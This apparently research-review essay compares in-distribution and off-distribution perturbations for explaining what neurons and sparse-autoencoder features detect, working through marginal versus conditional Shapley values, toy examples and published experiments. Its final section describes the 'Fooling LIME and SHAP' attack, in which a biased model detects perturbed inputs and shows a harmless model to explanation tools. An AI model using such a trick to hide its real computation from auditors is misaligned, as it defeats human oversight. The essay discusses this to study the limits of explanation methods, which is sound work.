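# Do in-distribution perturbations give a more faithful account of what a network unit detects?

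## What a unit detects and how changing its input tests this

Input perturbation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher takes an input that makes the part respond, changes some of that input, runs the network again and records how the response changes. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers use it on both language and image models. The changed input can be something nobody would write or photograph, such as a sentence with a word blanked out or a picture with a grey square over it. It can also be plausible, such as a sentence with one word replaced by another sensible one or a picture with a patch repainted to fit the scene. These two kinds of change can lead to different descriptions of the same part, and researchers disagree about which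 description deserves more trust.

### Neurons, features and activations

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Its layers then update these vectors one after another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two blocks in each layer. An attention block carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward block works on each token's vector separately. The neurons sit in the feedforward block. Each neuron has a learned list of weights *w*. The network multiplies *w* entry by entry with the incoming vector *h*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve *g*:

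activation = *g*(*h* · *w*)

The result is a single number, the neuron's activation at that token. It is usually large when the incoming vector lines up with the weights, so one can think of the weights as a pattern and the activation as a measure of how well the input matches it. The pattern may involve earlier words as well as the current one, because the attention blocks have already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

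*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from a small language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. One neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) activates on the token "except" when "everyone" or one of certain other tokens comes before it. In "Everyone except Tom came", its activation should be high at "except" and low at the other words. "Tom came" does not affect the activation at "except", because this kind of model processes text from left to right. Activations differ in scale between neurons, so Foote and colleagues divide each one by the neuron's highest activation in the training data and say that the neuron fires when the result is above 0.5.

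Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are usually called polysemantic. Another neuron in the same model, for example, responds to a Dutch phrase, to variations on the English "a fun, over the top" and to a phrase in Swedish. Anthropic (2023) pointed to a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

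The alternative that many researchers adopted is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Given the vector *z* at some point in the model, the SAE produces

*z* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + a constant

Each direction *d* is a feature, and the number *f* in front of it is that feature's activation. To compute *f*, the SAE multiplies *z* by another learned list of weights, adds a constant and, in the standard design, sets any negative result to zero. Training pushes the sum towards *z* and penalises large activations, so most features are zero on any given token. The SAE has more features than *z* has entries, so it can separate what a single neuron would mix. Ferrando and colleagues mention a feature in a two-layer model that is active in questions starting with "Which". The sum does not match *z*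 exactly, and in one study they cite, the remaining error was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in *z*.

By late 2026, it was again an open question whether neurons or features are the better choice. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

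The perturbation test does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because it needs one number per token and both neurons and features provide one. Here, "unit" means a single neuron or feature whose activation someone wants to explain.

Changing a unit's input and watching its activation can explain when the unit fires, but not what its firing does to the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's output in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

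### What the strongest examples leave open

The most common way to describe a unit is to run the model over a large collection of texts, sort them by the unit's highest activation, and look for what the top few have in common. Neuroscope, a public catalogue that Foote and colleagues relied on, lists 20 texts of 1,024 tokens each for every neuron. When there are many units to describe, a language model reads the top texts and writes a summary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) criticises this practice as correlational.

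Suppose that in all 20 texts for the "except" neuron, the activation peaks inside a phrase such as "everyone except Tom". The neuron might activate on the word "except" anywhere, on "except" only after a word for a whole group, on any phrase that leaves somebody out, or on "except" in the kind of informal writing where such phrases are common. Every text on the list has all of these features, so each supports all four descriptions equally well. To separate them, we would need a text that contains "except" but not "everyone". But if the neuron doesn't activate on that text, the list will leave it out, because it includes only texts with high activation.

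The same problem arises with images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a neuron that seems to detect baseballs, judging by the photographs that activate it most. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image raised the possibility that the neuron responds to stripes, like the stitching on the ball, rather than to baseballs as such. It is similarly unclear whether a second neuron detects animal faces or snouts, and whether a third detects clouds or fluffiness. The photographs show what a neuron responds to in practice, but they don't separate the cause of the response from whatever usually appears with it.

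Adding texts on which the unit doesn't fire partly solves this problem. In many English sentences, "except" follows a word other than "everyone", and comparing these with the top examples would rule out the first description. But some words almost always follow the same word, as "Faso" follows "Burkina". If a unit fires at the end of that country's name, no realistic amount of ordinary text would show whether "Burkina" matters.

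Lists of top examples can also mislead in other ways. Ferrando and colleagues relay a warning that a unit's weaker activations may call for a different interpretation from its strongest ones, and Foote and colleagues note that a neuron with a consistent pattern in one dataset can respond to other concepts in another. Perturbation alone does not solve these problems because it has to start from some text, and a test that starts from the Dutch phrase would not show how the unit responds to the Swedish one.

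### The perturbation test

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods for explaining models all simulate the removal of part of the input and measure what changes. The paper connects this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, by which a circumstance is at least part of the cause of an effect if the effect disappears when that circumstance is absent and everything else stays the same. The 26 methods differ in how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. For explaining a unit, the behaviour to measure is its activation, but it is harder to choose how to remove part of the input.

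The test itself is short. The researcher picks a text and the token at which to read off the activation, then divides the text into input parts, usually single tokens. Some parts stay. For the others the researcher draws replacements from a perturbation distribution, which is the rule that fixes what may go into the gaps and how often. The network runs on the changed text, and the researcher reads the activation at the same token as before. If the rule involves chance, several draws and an average are necessary. The change in activation is

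Δ = *a*(*x*) − E[*a*(*x*′)]

where *a*(*x*) is the activation on the original text, *x*′ is a changed text and E stands for the average over draws. Suppose the "except" neuron has an activation of 4.0 on the original sentence and an average of 0.4 once other words replace "everyone". Then Δ is 3.6. A value near zero would mean that the replacement made no difference, and a negative value that the original word was holding the activation down. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, express the change as a share of the original, 1 − *a*(*x*′)/*a*(*x*), which comes to 0.9 in this example.

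Removing one part of the input at a time can miss parts that matter. If either of two words is enough to activate the unit, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Methods that remove parts in many different combinations avoid this but need many more runs.

For text there are three main choices of replacement, here for the word "everyone" in "everyone except Tom":

- Mask: a special symbol that stands for no word at all.
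- Random word: any word from the vocabulary, regardless of the sentence, for instance "granite".
- Language-model substitute: a word that a second model rates as likely in the gap, for instance "nobody".

Deleting the word also creates a new text, in which "except" comes earlier and follows a different word. Replacing the word with a random one is a case of marginal replacement, where the substitute is chosen without regard to the rest of the text. A language model's substitute is based on the remaining words, so it approximates conditional replacement.

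The choice of substitute matters because Δ compares the original word with its replacement. "Granite except Tom" would probably silence the neuron, and we would then attribute its firing to "everyone". If the substitute is another word that activates the neuron, the activation stays high and we would attribute none of it to "everyone". Both results are valid, since the first compares "everyone" with an arbitrary word and the second compares it with a close alternative. Together they suggest that the neuron depends on a small class of words that includes "everyone", a conclusion neither test would support alone.

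### Inputs the network was and was not trained on

An in-distribution input is of a kind that occurs in the network's training data, while an off-distribution input is of a kind that never or almost never occurs there. Many papers call these inputs "on-manifold" and "off-manifold", where the manifold is the region that real data occupy among all possible inputs. For a model trained on ordinary English, "nobody except Tom" is in-distribution and "granite except Tom" is off-distribution, although each of its words is common.

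The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text is not sharp. Large text collections contain typing errors, word lists and gibberish, so a sentence that seems strange to a reader may be less unusual in the network's training data. Using a language model to choose substitute words does not guarantee realistic text either. That model was trained on its own data, and the words it rates as likely may be unusual in the data of the network under study. If it fills several gaps independently, each word can suit its place while the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

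Δ is harder to interpret when the changed input is off-distribution, because the network received little or no correction on such inputs during training and its activations there may be erratic. The "except" neuron stops activating on "granite except Tom", probably because "everyone" is missing, but possibly because the sentence is odd. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) records the same complaint about some methods for explaining a model's predictions, which critics fault for evaluating the model on "impossible data points".

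### Faithful to behaviour or to computation

Chen and colleagues concluded that no single way of removing inputs is right in general, because an explanation can aim to be true to the data or true to the model. By extension, an account of a unit is true to the data if it depends only on what the unit does on in-distribution inputs. It is true to the model if it credits only the input parts that the unit's computation uses.

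Suppose neuron A fires on the token "Faso" whatever comes before it, while neuron B fires on "Faso" only if "Burkina" comes directly before it. The two have practically the same activations on ordinary text, since "Faso" hardly ever appears there without "Burkina". An account that is true to the data must therefore be the same for both neurons, but one that is true to the model must differ, because only B uses "Burkina". No test that keeps strictly to in-distribution inputs can tell the two apart. Replacing "Burkina" with a random word can, since A fires on "granite Faso" and B does not.

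That is a real advantage of unnatural inputs, but not every unnatural input is a good guide to the computation. Imagine a neuron C that works like B, except that, by an accident of training, it also fires when a mask symbol precedes "Faso". A researcher who masks "Burkina" would see the activation stay high and conclude that the word plays no part, even though it does on every real text. Replacing "Burkina" with a random word would have shown that the word matters, though for some other neuron a mask might be the safer choice.

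Whether in-distribution perturbations give a more faithful account may therefore depend on what the account is meant to describe. If it is meant to describe the unit's behaviour on real data, they have an advantage, because responses to impossible sentences are irrelevant. If it is meant to describe the computation, they can leave unclear how the unit treats each of two input parts that always occur together, and testing this requires some departure from realistic text. A developer who wants a unit to serve as an alarm on ordinary traffic needs to know when it fires on that traffic, but one who worries about attackers also needs to test other inputs, since attackers choose their own. Ferrando and colleagues note that inputs built to drive units to extreme activations can produce off-distribution behaviour, and that researchers have already used such inputs to get models to produce unacceptable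 output.

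## Two ways to fill in removed inputs and what each one credits

Removing words one at a time can miss some that matter. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which averages over removals in every combination. Most of the argument over realistic and unrealistic replacements comes from people who use Shapley values to explain the outputs of prediction models and disagree about how to fill in the removed inputs.

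### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. A group of parties is worth 1 if it can win the vote and 0 if it can't. The parties join a coalition one by one, and each gets credit for the rise in worth when it joins. No party has a majority alone and any two have one together, so the credit always goes to the party that joins second. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit, which is its Shapley value, is 1/3, even for party C with only 2 seats.

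To explain a unit, input parts take the place of the players and the activation takes the place of the payoff. Let *n* be the number of parts, and let *v*(*S*) be the unit's expected activation when only the parts in the set *S* are known. This *v* is the value function. The Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ *w*(*S*) · [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)], with *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

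The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The weight *w*(*S*) is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two parts the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½[*v*(1) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(1,2) − *v*(2)]

This is the only rule that has all four of the following properties, which seem reasonable for sharing out credit. The values add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none), which here is the difference between the activation on this text and the average activation. Parts that always contribute equally get equal credit. A part that never changes *v* gets zero. If two games are added together, each part's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

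The properties don't specify how to compute *v*. A network computes an activation only for a complete input, so the researcher has to decide what it means to know only part of an input. The calculation is also slow, because *n* parts have 2ⁿ subsets, about a million for a text of 20 tokens. Software therefore samples some of the subsets. The best-known package is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

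### Marginal and conditional value functions

Write *x* for the text to explain and *X* for a text drawn at random from the data. The subscript *s* marks the parts to keep and *r* marks the rest. Marginal replacement takes the rest from any random text:

*v*(*S*) = E[*a*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]

Conditional replacement takes the rest only from texts that share the kept parts:

*v*(*S*) = E[*a*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]

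If the kept word is "Faso", marginal replacement puts some unrelated word in front of it, while conditional replacement nearly always puts "Burkina" back. The two value functions agree when the input parts are statistically independent, but the words of a text depend on each other.

Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain these names by the difference between seeing a value and setting it. Someone who sees "Faso" in a text learns that "Burkina" is probably there too, because both words have a common cause in the writer's decision to mention the country. Someone who types "Faso" into a text learns nothing about the other words. Setting the input by hand cuts its link to the common cause, so the other inputs keep the distribution they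 had before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes such an intervention as "do", this gives

E[*a* | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)] = E[*a*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. This step requires knowing only that a program's inputs cause its output. It doesn't matter how the things the inputs represent affect one another in the world, since a user can enter values that differ from the real ones. The intervention breaks only the correlations between kept and replaced parts. The replaced parts stay correlated with each other because they come from one text.

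### Five units that agree on all real data

Take a collection of texts in which "Burkina" and "Faso" are both present with probability ½ and both absent with probability ½. Let *x*₁ be 1 if "Burkina" is present and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ do the same for "Faso". The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) then never occur. Five units respond to these two words:

- *x*₁ alone: the activation equals *x*₁.
- *x*₂ alone: the activation equals *x*₂.
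- OR: the activation is 1 if at least one word is present.
- AND: the activation is 1 only if both are.
- E: the activation equals *x*₁, except that it is 2 on the impossible input (0,1).

All five have an activation of 0 when both words are absent and 1 when both are present, so no text in the collection distinguishes them. The earlier neuron A, which fires on "Faso" whatever comes before it, corresponds to *x*₂ alone. Neuron B, which fires only if "Burkina" is also present, corresponds to AND. The task is to explain the activation of 1 at (1,1).

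With conditional replacement, *v*(none) is the average activation, ½. If "Burkina" is present then "Faso" must be too, so *v*(1) = 1. For the same reason *v*(2) = 1, and *v*(1,2) = 1 because that is the original input. This gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

and φ₂ = ¼ likewise. The activations on (1,0) and (0,1) never enter the calculation, so the result is the same for all five units.

With marginal replacement, *v*(none) is still ½ and *v*(1,2) is still 1. But "Faso" is now present only half the time when "Burkina" stays, so *v*(1) = ½*a*(1,0) + ½ and, by the same step, *v*(2) = ½*a*(0,1) + ½. Putting these into the formula gives

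φ₁ = ¼ + ¼[*a*(1,0) − *a*(0,1)]

φ₂ = ¼ − ¼[*a*(1,0) − *a*(0,1)]

Each pair in the table gives the credit for "Burkina" first. The last column shows how far the activation falls after marginal replacement of a single word.

| Unit | *a*(1,0) | *a*(0,1) | Conditional Shapley values | Marginal Shapley values | Fall when one word goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ alone | 1 | 0 | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
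| *x*₂ alone | 0 | 1 | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) | (0, ½) |
| OR | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (0, 0) |
| AND | 0 | 0 | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (½, ½) |
| E | 1 | 2 | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) | (−½, 0) |

Conditional replacement cannot distinguish the units, even with better estimates or more data of the same kind. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows more generally that two models that both fit the data well have similar conditional explanations, even if they compute different things. Marginal explanations can differ between such models, and may not even be well defined if one treats models that agree on the data as the same model.

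Marginal replacement does separate *x*₁ alone from *x*₂ alone and gives no credit to the word that a unit ignores. Unit E shows its weakness. E matches *x*₁ alone on every text that occurs, yet "Faso" gets all the credit and "Burkina" none. E does use both words, so giving "Faso" some credit is faithful to the model. But the amount depends on E's activation on a single input that nobody will ever write. If that activation were 3 instead of 2, the credit for "Burkina" would drop to −¼.

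OR and AND have the same marginal Shapley values because only the difference between *a*(1,0) and *a*(0,1) counts, and it is zero for both units. Removing one word at a time gives different results for the two units. The OR unit stays fully active when either word is removed, while the AND unit loses half its activation on average. Averaging over combinations therefore gives the OR unit's two words nonzero scores, but it also hides the fact that either word would have been enough. A researcher who has computed *v* for all the subsets can report both the Shapley values and the effects of removing each word alone. With conditional replacement, the last column would contain only zeros, because the removed word is always filled back in based on the one that remains.

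Drawing every replaced word independently also separates OR from AND. *v*(none) is then the average over all four combinations, ¾ for OR and ¼ for AND, and the Shapley values become (⅛, ⅛) for OR and (⅜, ⅜) for AND. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the AND function on this same distribution to show that independent draws are a different method from drawing all the replacements from one real example. For text, filling each gap with its own random word can therefore give different credits from copying the missing words out of another text.

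### Correlated inputs in a linear unit

Words that always occur together are an extreme case, but weaker correlations have a similar effect. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, *a*(*x*) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ. The marginal Shapley values are then

φⱼ = βⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*X*ⱼ])

An input with a weight of zero gets no credit. For the conditional version, take a unit with activation *x*₁ that ignores a second input *x*₂. Let both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The best guess of *x*₁ from *x*₂ is ρ*x*₂, so *v*(2) = ρ*x*₂, while *v*(none) = 0 and *v*(1) = *v*(1,2) = *x*₁. The conditional Shapley values are

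φ₁ = *x*₁ − ½ρ*x*₂ and φ₂ = ½ρ*x*₂

If both inputs are 1 and ρ is 0.8, the unit's only real input gets 0.6 and the one it ignores gets 0.4.

Chen and colleagues saw this in a linear model trained on health records from 25,535 people in a US survey. The model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and its marginal credit was zero. It still received conditional credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and the credit of those inputs shrank. They point out that this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through correlated inputs even when its designers have left the attribute out. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such inputs.

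### The arguments for each version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead estimated the conditional distribution, for instance by fitting a normal distribution or by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the kept inputs. In their view, *v*(*S*) should be as close as possible to the model's actual output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The conditional expectation is the estimate of that output with the smallest average squared error, whereas marginal replacement does not use the information the known inputs carry about the missing ones.

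Covert and colleagues also show that if a model estimates the probability of some outcome *Y*, conditional replacement is the only way to extend it to partial inputs while staying consistent with the data distribution and the laws of probability. The extended model then estimates the probability of *Y* given only the known inputs.

Janzing and colleagues reply that the approximation was the right quantity all along and that attempts to replace it make SHAP worse. In their main example, which uses the same two-input distribution as above, the function equals *x*₁, but conditional replacement also gives credit to the irrelevant *x*₂. This is consistent with the rule that a part with no influence gets zero, because the rule concerns influence on *v*, and under conditional replacement *v* depends on *x*₂ even though the function does not. But someone who wants to know what a program uses cares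 about influence on the function.

Each group found its own method more accurate in experiments. Aas and colleagues used simulated data with three or ten inputs and measured how far the estimates were from the "true" Shapley values, which they defined by the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues used linear functions, on simulated data and on smartphone motion recordings, and measured how far the estimates were from βⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*X*ⱼ]), which is the marginal Shapley value. These tests show how well a program estimates the quantity its designers had already chosen, but they cannot show which quantity is the right one to choose.

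Sundararajan and Najmi object to a common argument for Shapley values in general, that only they have the four properties. They describe seven ways earlier papers used the Shapley value to explain individual predictions, which can give very different credits for the same prediction. They also tested conditional values on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten inputs, but the other seven still received credit.

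Their own proposal replaces each removed input with its value in one fixed reference input, the baseline. It needs no distribution, and they prove that it is the only method with a longer list of properties that refer to the model itself. But the credits depend on the baseline, and the mixtures of input and baseline may be unrealistic. With (0,0) as the baseline in the five-unit example, all of E's credit again goes to "Faso". Replacing words with a mask symbol is also a baseline method, and its baseline consists entirely of masks.

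*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise by multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that improbable inputs count for little. E's odd activation would then count for nothing, but so would every activation on (1,0) and (0,1). With (0,0) as the baseline, all five units would get (¼, ¼), as they do under conditional replacement.

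Chen and colleagues support their view that the choice depends on the purpose with two cases. In the first, an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, and changing something the bank's model ignores won't help. Using data from an online lender, they ranked each applicant's inputs by credit and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because marginal credit in a linear model, βⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*X*ⱼ]), is exactly the amount by which the score changes when input *j* moves to its average. Even so, it shows that marginal credit is useful for finding which inputs an applicant should change.

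In their opposite case, a biologist wants to learn which measurements are related to an outcome and has little interest in the model itself. A model that relies on few inputs may use one of several correlated measurements and ignore the others. Conditional values give some credit to the ignored measurements and, in their experiment, recovered more of the inputs that mattered to the outcome.

### The dispute in 2026

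Researchers had not settled the question by September 2026. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) develops the conditional version but writes that it is not the only defensible one. In Gnasso's view, marginal values describe the effect of intervening on inputs, and conditional values describe which inputs carry information about the prediction in the data.

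Papers from the same year disagree on which version is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common. The marginal version seems to be more common in practice, since the most widely used software packages compute it, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Papers also apply the labels inconsistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas and colleagues under the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi under the observational one, the reverse of how Chen and colleagues had classified them.

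Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify methods by five choices, including the value function and the perturbation distribution, and conclude that every method makes assumptions. For Shapley values, they think the value function is often the most important choice. They propose a ten-item checklist so that papers state their assumptions along with their results.

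Conditional values can also mislead someone interested in the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. If the reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast already explains the result. The Shapley value for carbohydrates is therefore negative, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. They correct this by treating the other inputs as set by intervention, but their method requires knowing what causes what in the data.

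In the largest test with users, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026) gave 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value and collected 3,735 case reviews. The version that draws each removed input independently scored highest for clarity, with odds of a "clear" rating about 1.5 times the average. Conditional and ordinary marginal values scored slightly above average, but neither difference was statistically significant. No version reliably made decisions more accurate, but conditional values raised the odds of higher confidence to about 1.6 times those without any explanation.

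These ratings don't show which version is more faithful, because a clear explanation can still be unfaithful. The comparison was also slightly uneven. To save time, the researchers trained a small model to predict each set of Shapley values. The model's top-ranked input matched that of a slower, more exact calculation in 63 per cent of cases for the conditional version and 80 per cent for the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for language and images, because they tested only tabular data.

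### From a model's output to a hidden unit

Nearly all of this work explains the output of a prediction model, but the formulas also apply to a unit inside a network because they work with any function that turns a complete input into a number. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), for example, treats SAE features as functions of a language model's input tokens, although it assigns credit to the tokens using gradients rather than by replacing words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies what SAE features do rather than what activates them. It uses SHAP to rank the features and compares the ranking with the effects of switching features off or strengthening them.

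Janzing and colleagues' argument applies fully to hidden units, since a researcher can set every token by hand and the network computes the activation from those tokens alone. Suppose a unit in a left-to-right language model fires on "Burkina", and the researcher reads its activation at that token. The next token, "Faso", cannot affect the activation. Yet if the two words always occur together, as in the five-unit example, conditional Shapley values give "Faso" half of the credit. Leaving later tokens out of the calculation solves this problem, but credit can spread in the same way among earlier tokens, and the researcher does not know beforehand which of those the unit ignores.

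However, the guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs is less useful in a language model than in a small linear model. Standard attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so few have exactly no influence. Marginal values for unimportant words will be small but rarely zero, and someone has to choose a threshold below which to ignore them.

The argument of Aas and colleagues for the conditional value function still holds. This function is the best guess of a unit's activation from the kept words, so it is useful for predicting when the unit will fire on ordinary text. The proof by Covert and colleagues does not carry over in the same way, because it requires a model that estimates a target *Y*, and training does not assign a target to a hidden unit. Choosing a target for the unit, such as whether a text is about West Africa, would assume an answer to the researcher's question.

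Martin and Haufe's breakfast problem takes a different form here, because a word in the input is never an effect of the unit's activation, whereas the glucose reading in their example is an effect of the disease that the model predicts. Still, keeping one word can make two others informative about each other, so conditional credit may go to a word that is connected to the unit only through this association.

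Conditional replacement is also harder for text than for tables. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when each value in an input occurs nowhere else in the data, every part of the input gets the same average share of the credit, regardless of what the model computes. This happens because any one value identifies the whole example, so whichever part comes first in an order gets all the credit. Single words recur in text, but many combinations of ten words occur only once, even in a large collection. Researchers therefore need a language model to suggest likely replacements, and the credit depends partly on that second model.

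Marginal replacement avoids this problem but still has the one unit E illustrates. How serious that problem is depends on how often real units behave erratically on inputs that never occur in the data, and only experiments on such inputs can show this.

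## Unreliable responses to unrealistic inputs, and attributions that avoid them

Critics of marginal replacement suspect that real networks, like unit E, often respond erratically to inputs that never occur in the data. They base this on how training works and on experiments in which unrealistic inputs led to wrong explanations.

### What training does not settle

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training data:

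*L* = (1/*N*) Σ error(*x*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the *N* training examples, so an input that never occurs in the data adds nothing to *L*. Two networks with the same outputs on every training example have the same *L*, however much they differ on other inputs.

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes how much models can differ on unrealistic inputs while giving the same outputs on real data. If a model has *n* inputs but only *d* hidden causes produce them, the data satisfy *n* − *d* equations, apart from noise. Each equation sets an expression to zero, so adding a multiple of that expression to one of the model's inputs doesn't change its output on real data. In the example of the two words, the equation is *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0. A unit that computes *x*₁ therefore has the same activation on all real texts as one that computes *x*₁ + 5(*x*₁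 − *x*₂), but on "Faso" alone the first has an activation of 0 and the second has an activation of −5.

Training constrains a hidden unit even less than an output, because it sets no target for the unit's activation. The unit's responses to strange inputs are still not completely arbitrary. The weights that process "granite" and "Faso" in ordinary texts also process "granite Faso", and the result may well be sensible, but the training data provide no check on whether it is.

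The effect on an average can be large. If a share *q* of the replacements produces unrealistic texts, the average activation is

E[*a*] = (1 − *q*) · (average on realistic texts) + *q* · (average on unrealistic texts)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 4.0 on the original text, and averages 0.2 on realistic replacements and 3.0 on unrealistic ones. If nine in ten replacements are unrealistic, the overall average is 2.72. The measured drop in activation is therefore 1.28, whereas realistic replacements alone would give 3.8. More samples would make the estimate of 2.72 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.2.

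Shapley values make this worse because, for many of the sets in the formula, only a few parts of the input are kept and the rest come from another example. Frye and colleagues show that replacing the missing pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from random other digits produces a jumble of strokes. Their digit classifier made sensible predictions on these mixtures only when most of the pixels came from the original image.

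### Experiments with outliers and census records

To test whether this leads to wrong explanations, Frye and colleagues made artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each of their 10,000 data points had 20 inputs and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the hidden value. In the remaining 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. They made eight such data sets with different amounts of noise and trained an isolation forest, a standard program for finding outliers, on each, and it classified every point correctly.

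A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five inputs. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often.

The errors came from the mixtures. Suppose an outlier's last 15 inputs are all normal. We keep seven of them and replace the other 13 inputs, including the five that made the data point unusual, with values from a random data point. Half the time, that random point has the opposite hidden value, so the seven original inputs don't match the 13 new ones. The forest then classifies the mixture as an outlier, even though the five unusual inputs are gone.

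Frye and colleagues see this as uncontrolled behaviour outside the data. But the forest is arguably working correctly, because the mixture is unlike the rest of the data. The problem is the comparison, which should show how the forest scores a normal point but instead shows how it scores a new outlier. The same could happen with a unit that detects garbled text. Replacing words at random would keep its activation high, or even raise it, and so hide which words had originally activated it.

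Their second experiment used records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. A neural network predicted from 13 inputs whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Frye and colleagues then trained it further with an extra penalty:

error + 3 · |*f*(*x* with sex = 1) − *f*(*x* with sex = 0)|

The penalty is zero if changing the entry for sex does not change the prediction. The retrained network agreed with the original on 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate, yet its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks.

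Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a bias, because a model can predict a person's sex from the other inputs. The marginal value is still correct about the computation, since changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. Like neurons A and B, the two networks behave almost alike but compute different things, so neither explanation is wrong about what it measures.

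In a third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The original forest's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data, matched these gains. The conditional values therefore measure how useful each answer is for predicting the outcome, which may differ from how much the original forest relies on it.

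### Models built to mislead

In the census experiment, the network really had stopped using the entry for sex. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues went further in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) and built models that use a sensitive input in every real case, while explanations attribute the output to other inputs. LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results.

The attack takes advantage of the fact that perturbed inputs look different from real ones. The attacker first builds a biased model *f*, which decides by race alone, and a harmless-looking model ψ, which uses only one or two irrelevant inputs. Next, the attacker copies real records, changes some randomly chosen entries, and trains a classifier to tell the changed records from the real ones. The final model combines all three:

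*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if the classifier considers *x* real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

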